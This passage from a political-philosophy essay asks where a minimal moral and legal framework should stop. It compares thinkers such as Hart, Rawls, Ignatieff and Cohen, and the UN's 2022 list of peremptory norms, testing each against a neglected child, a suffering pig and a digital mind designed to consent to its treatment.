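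## Where a minimum could stop

Anyone who wants to keep a framework thin has to decide where its rules stop, then persuade people who wanted a different limit to respect it. A stable limit meets three conditions. People with different values can tell where it lies. There is a reason to stop there rather than a step earlier or later. When a new victim falls outside the limit, its supporters can either justify leaving the victim out or extend the rules to cover the victim without giving up their original reason.

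A limit can look stable for years because nobody is able to cross it. In 1984 a British committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed that no laboratory should keep a human embryo alive for more than 14 days. The limit was clear and had a reason behind it, since around then the embryo forms the first trace of a body and can no longer split into twins. Many countries adopted the limit, but no laboratory could yet keep an embryo alive that long. In 2016 two teams came within a day or two of it. Five years later the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, dropped the 14-day limit from its list of forbidden research. Proposed limits on digital minds are as untested as the embryo rule was before 2016.

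### Rules that every society needs or recognises

The smallest minimum would contain only the right to leave a community, which is close to what Kukathas defends. The reason for stopping there is that a community's authority over its members depends on their willingness to stay. But the right needs some support, because people can't leave if their neighbours kill or imprison them. Nozick's later work provides that support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he wrote in 2001 that a society may use force only to uphold an "ethics of respect", a set of rights against interference by others.

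Hart looked for a minimum in facts about human beings. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he assumed that most people want to survive and listed five facts about them. They can easily injure one another. Nobody is strong enough to dominate the rest alone for long. Their concern for others, their resources, and their foresight and self-control are all limited. He concluded that any lasting society needs rules against violence, some form of property, and a way to make promises binding. It also needs punishments, since otherwise people who obeyed the rules would lose out to people who didn't. Hart called these rules the minimum content of natural law.

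People of any religion or politics can accept Hart's five facts, so they can easily agree on his limit. But he saw that a society can survive without protecting everyone in it, as slave-owning societies had done. His argument therefore shows that a society must have some rules against violence, but not whom those rules must protect. He also noted that the facts could change. If people had shells like giant crabs and could extract food from the air, rules about violence and property might lose their point.

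The American political theorist Michael Walzer began *Thick and Thin* (1994) by recalling television pictures of marchers in Prague in 1989 who carried signs reading "Truth" and "Justice". He understood at once what they wanted, although he knew little of their history. Walzer thought that people learn a detailed morality from their own society and discover what it shares with other moralities mostly in a crisis. He thought the shared part would probably consist of rules against murder, deceit, torture, oppression and tyranny.

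Walzer's list passes the test of recognition almost by definition, but people who agree on a word can still disagree about which cases it covers. Nearly everyone opposes oppression, yet Okin and the elders she criticised would apply the word to very different households. Walzer accepted that he and the marchers might disagree once they began to design a health service.

### Limits on what outsiders may enforce

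In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), the American philosopher John Rawls asked which rights outsiders may insist on. His list covers life (including security and the means of subsistence), freedom from slavery and forced labour, some freedom of conscience, personal property, and similar treatment of similar cases. It leaves out equal political rights. Rawls would tolerate a society that reserved its highest offices for members of one religion, provided it consulted its other groups and helped dissenters emigrate.

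Rawls ended the list there because he wanted a society that honours these rights to be safe from sanctions and invasion. A right therefore belongs on the list only if violating it could justify such measures. This is a good reason for a short list when enforcing rights can mean war. It is weaker under a central authority that could correct smaller wrongs without war, although Rawls also thought that decent societies deserve respect even when they are unjust.

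Galston, whose conditions for a meaningful exit right are demanding, would also let the state protect human life and the normal development of basic capacities (*Liberal Pluralism*, 2002). The state could stop a sect from sacrificing people, and stop parents from binding an infant's skull or starving a child so badly that she doesn't grow. He believes that there are many good ways to live, with no single ranking of them, but that some evils ruin any life. However, it is much harder to say what counts as "normal" in a child's education than in her growth.

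A ban on extreme involuntary suffering is based on the victim's experience, so it applies whatever the victim's community or species. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued in 1789 that what matters about an animal is whether it can suffer, not whether it can reason or talk. Karl Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher, wrote in 1945 that suffering is a direct appeal for help, and that there is no similar appeal to make a contented person happier. He also thought people could agree on the worst evils more easily than on an ideal society.

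The word "involuntary" exempts the pain of ascetics and marathon runners, and "extreme" exempts the ordinary pain that goes with most ways of life. But pain varies by degrees, with no natural point at which it becomes extreme. The ban would also allow a community to kill or enslave people painlessly. It is plainly too narrow to be a complete framework, but it could be one rule among several.

### Ignatieff and Cohen on how short the list must be

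Ignatieff (2000), in *Human Rights as Politics, Human Rights as Idolatry*, argued that human rights can win universal assent only as a "thin" account of what is right. He wanted to defend them without claiming that people are sacred or have an innate dignity, because such claims divide believers from unbelievers. He argued instead from history that people who can't protect themselves risk losing their lives. He therefore based the minimum on agency, meaning each person's capacity to pursue their own aims without interference, as long as those aims don't obviously harm others.

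Ignatieff's test of legitimacy is the victim's consent. If people freely seek protection from an abuse, their abusers' objections carry little weight. The victims must still prove the abuse and show that it was more than an inconvenience. The test gives outsiders a reason to act that doesn't depend on their opinion of a community. Mill similarly thought outsiders should wait for a plea from the Mormon wives before acting.

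The American philosopher Cohen (2004), in *Minimalism About Human Rights*, replied that Ignatieff had conflated two ideas. A list can have a minimal *justification*, meaning that it doesn't rest on any one religion or philosophy, or minimal *content*, meaning that it protects little beyond bodily safety. Cohen accepts the first but denies that it leads to the second. It would do so only if drafters had to limit the list to what existing traditions already share, and traditions can change. The Catholic Church long taught that error has no rights, but in the 1960s it came to defend religious freedom by reinterpreting human dignity, an idea it already held. A list limited to what traditions shared a generation earlier would have left that freedom out.

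Cohen bases human rights on membership. A political society treats someone as a member if its institutions give her interests due consideration, both in making decisions and in what they decide. This supports rights to education and an adequate standard of living, and some process that represents people's interests. But he still wants human rights to require less than justice does. A society should have room to govern itself, its members may have a duty to obey laws that aren't fully just, and reasonable people disagree about justice. He even denies that there is a human right to democracy, although he thinks that justice requires it, in *Is there a Human Right to Democracy?* 

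Cohen's argument about content is more convincing. Ignatieff concedes that even his short list may not win universal assent, because people whose power it threatens are unlikely to accept it. Shortening the list further to please them would gain little. But Ignatieff's limit is easier to see, because outsiders can often establish that a prisoner has asked for help, while two honest observers may disagree about how much consideration a minority's interests are due.

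### The 2022 list of peremptory norms

International lawyers already have a short list. The International Law Commission (2022), a UN body of legal experts, annexed eight peremptory norms, which no treaty can override, to its conclusions on the subject:

- the prohibition of aggression
- the prohibition of genocide
- the prohibition of crimes against humanity
- the basic rules of international humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict
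- the prohibition of racial discrimination and apartheid
- the prohibition of slavery
- the prohibition of torture
- the right of self-determination

As an example, the Commission cites an old agreement in which the Saramaka, a community in Suriname, promised the Dutch that they would capture and return escaped slaves. An international court said in 1993 that the ban on slavery would make the agreement void if it were a treaty.

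Under the International Law Commission's conclusions, a norm is peremptory only if a "very large and representative majority" of states accepts that nobody may depart from it. But the Commission did not apply this test to its own list of peremptory norms. According to its *Peremptory norms of general international law (Jus cogens)*, it decided in 2019 to include only norms it had named in earlier work, and it did not try to define their scope.

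The Commission left the list open because other peremptory norms may already exist and new ones may emerge. It had once named others, including the bans on piracy and on massive pollution of the air or seas. An open list was sensible for lawyers who were describing the law and had not studied every candidate. It would be riskier in a thin framework, because a new peremptory norm ends existing treaties that conflict with it, so communities couldn't be sure which of their agreements would last.

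Governments argued about the list anyway. In *The UN ILC's Draft Conclusions on the Peremptory Norms*, Tladi (2024) reports that China, Morocco, Cameroon and Russia blocked a General Assembly resolution on the conclusions in 2022. All but Russia did so because of the list, and the main dispute was over self-determination. Tladi, who had led the Commission's work on the subject, points out that all four had been accused of breaching norms on the list. He worries that the Commission will now avoid sensitive subjects and settle for what all states will accept.

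A year later governments agreed on a weaker text than the Commission had asked for. The UN General Assembly's *Peremptory norms of general international law (jus cogens)* (2023) takes note of the conclusions and the list but doesn't commend them to governments. The United Nations' *Upholding Tradition of Consensus, Sixth Committee Concludes Seventy-Eighth Session* reports Mexico's delegate complaining that the committee had never seen "such a watered-down resolution". India had wanted to delete the list. Argentina accepted self-determination but held that, in the context of decolonisation, it applies only to peoples under foreign domination. According to the United Nations, another delegate thought the Commission "could have been more ambitious" and named more norms.

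### A child, an animal and a designed mind

No candidate minimum covers all three of these cases without an extra premise: a healthy girl whose loving parents refuse to let her learn to read, a pig in constant pain, and a digital mind whose makers designed it to agree to whatever they do to it.

| Limit | Child denied schooling | Animal | Digital mind designed to consent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
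| Exit alone | Covered if the right includes the skills to use it | Needs a separate rule on treatment | Needs a ban on designing the wish to stay |
| Hart's necessary rules | Need a duty to protect everyone, and a claim that literacy is necessary | Need a reason other than people's survival | Need a reason other than people's survival |
| Walzer's thin morality | Covered if societies agree that enforced ignorance is oppression | Probably covers only cruelty for its own sake | Needs people to recognise it as a victim |
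| Rawls's list | Needs schooling as a condition of another right | Needs rights for animals | Needs slavery to include contented programs |
| Galston's protections | Cover basic skills | Need to extend beyond human beings | Need a standard of normal development for new kinds of mind |
| Ban on extreme suffering | Needs lost opportunities to count as suffering | Covers the worst pain | Covers it if it suffers and its consent doesn't count |
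| Ignatieff's agency | Needs someone to claim protection for her | Needs animals to count as agents, and a guardian | Needs a claim that its makers denied it agency |
| Cohen's membership | Covered | Needs animals to count as members | Needs digital minds to count as members |
| The 2022 list | Needs a right to education | Needs a new entry | Needs slavery or torture to include programs |

It is easier to add a missing premise to some limits than to others. A defender of the right to exit can consistently accept that the girl must learn to read, because she can't use the right without some skills. Hart's argument is harder to extend to the pig. In his account, people restrain themselves towards one another because each is vulnerable to the rest, but farmers have little to fear from pigs. Hart's supporters would need a different argument to protect the pig.

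Cohen's account could cover the pig if people accepted Donaldson and Kymlicka's claim that domesticated animals are fellow citizens. The main advantage of Cohen's account is that it counts interests even when nobody complains, so a designed mind's agreement to its treatment wouldn't be enough to justify it. Ignatieff's test applies only when someone asks for help, so it wouldn't protect a mind that never asks. The girl may not ask either, if her parents have taught her that reading is wicked.

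The ban on extreme suffering covers only involuntary suffering, so designers who can make a mind agree to torment can argue that its torment is voluntary. Closing this loophole requires a rule that engineered consent doesn't count. The ban still would not cover a designed servant that felt no pain and enjoyed its work. To forbid this too, the ban's defenders would have to claim that servitude is wrong even when the servant likes it, and someone could use that claim against a monk who has vowed obedience. Unlike the designed servant, the monk had other wants before he made his vow, but a rule would have to make this distinction explicit.

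### Limits that hold because others will defend them

A limit may hold even if the reason for it is imperfect, as long as everyone expects everyone else to defend it. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling explained how such expectations form. He asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two had not agreed on a place or time. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. The booth had no special merit except that each person expected the other to think of it. Economists call such a solution a focal point.

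Schelling applied the idea to limits in war. Armies can agree on "no gas" without negotiating, because anyone can tell when somebody breaks it. "Some gas" leaves open how much, where and against whom. In 1997 the political scientist Barry Weingast used similar reasoning to explain how constitutions restrain rulers. A ruler can wrong one group with another's support unless both groups treat the same act as a signal to resist.

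Suppose that resisting an overreaching central authority costs a community *c*, and that success is worth *b* to it. If the community thinks that enough others will join with probability *q*, and that resistance will fail without them, it should resist when

q × b > c.

With *b* at 10 and *c* at 4, *q* must be above 40 percent. Suppose there are 100 communities and the authority backs down only if at least 60 resist. If each community independently has a 70 percent chance of recognising a breach, at least 60 will recognise it nearly 99 percent of the time. If the limit is somewhat vaguer and the chance is 50 percent, that happens only about 3 percent of the time. Communities that do see the breach will then expect too few others to resist, so most of them will do nothing, even if almost all of them support the limit.

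Law can strengthen the expectation that others will act. *Article 41 ARSIWA in Action?* (Berkes, 2026) discusses the rule that a serious breach of a peremptory norm has legal consequences for every other state, and applies it to an EU regulation on forced labour. These consequences give outsiders a reason to respond even when the victims are strangers.

Of the three proposed focal points, sentience, the capacity to have experiences such as pain, best explains why the pig matters. But it is the worst guide to when communities should act, because they have no agreed test for digital minds. The beings it protects also can't organise to defend it. If scientists found a reliable test, this judgement would change.

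The right to exit is easier to defend when the barrier is public, like a guarded gate, than when family or property holds people back. Any community that hopes to attract newcomers has an interest in opening the gate. But community leaders would have to do much of the defending, and many of them would rather keep their own members, so they may be slow to insist that another community let its members go.

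A fixed list is the best focal point of the three, provided that its entries name acts. In the disputes over the 2022 list, governments had few doubts about slavery but disagreed about who has a right to self-determination. The list should also be closed at any given time, since nobody can rally others to defend a boundary that officials may already have moved. But it should not be closed permanently, because the founders may be wrong about animals or digital minds. Amendments could require the very large and representative majority that the Commission demands. Each addition would then be a public decision that communities could oppose before it bound them.

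A list of forbidden acts could protect digital minds before anyone has a test for sentience. It might, for example, forbid developers to train a mind to welcome its own torment. Officials could check training records for violations without first proving that the mind feels anything, though they would need access to those records. A digital mind that is content to serve would remain unprotected until a large majority of communities decided that its contentment did not make its servitude acceptable.
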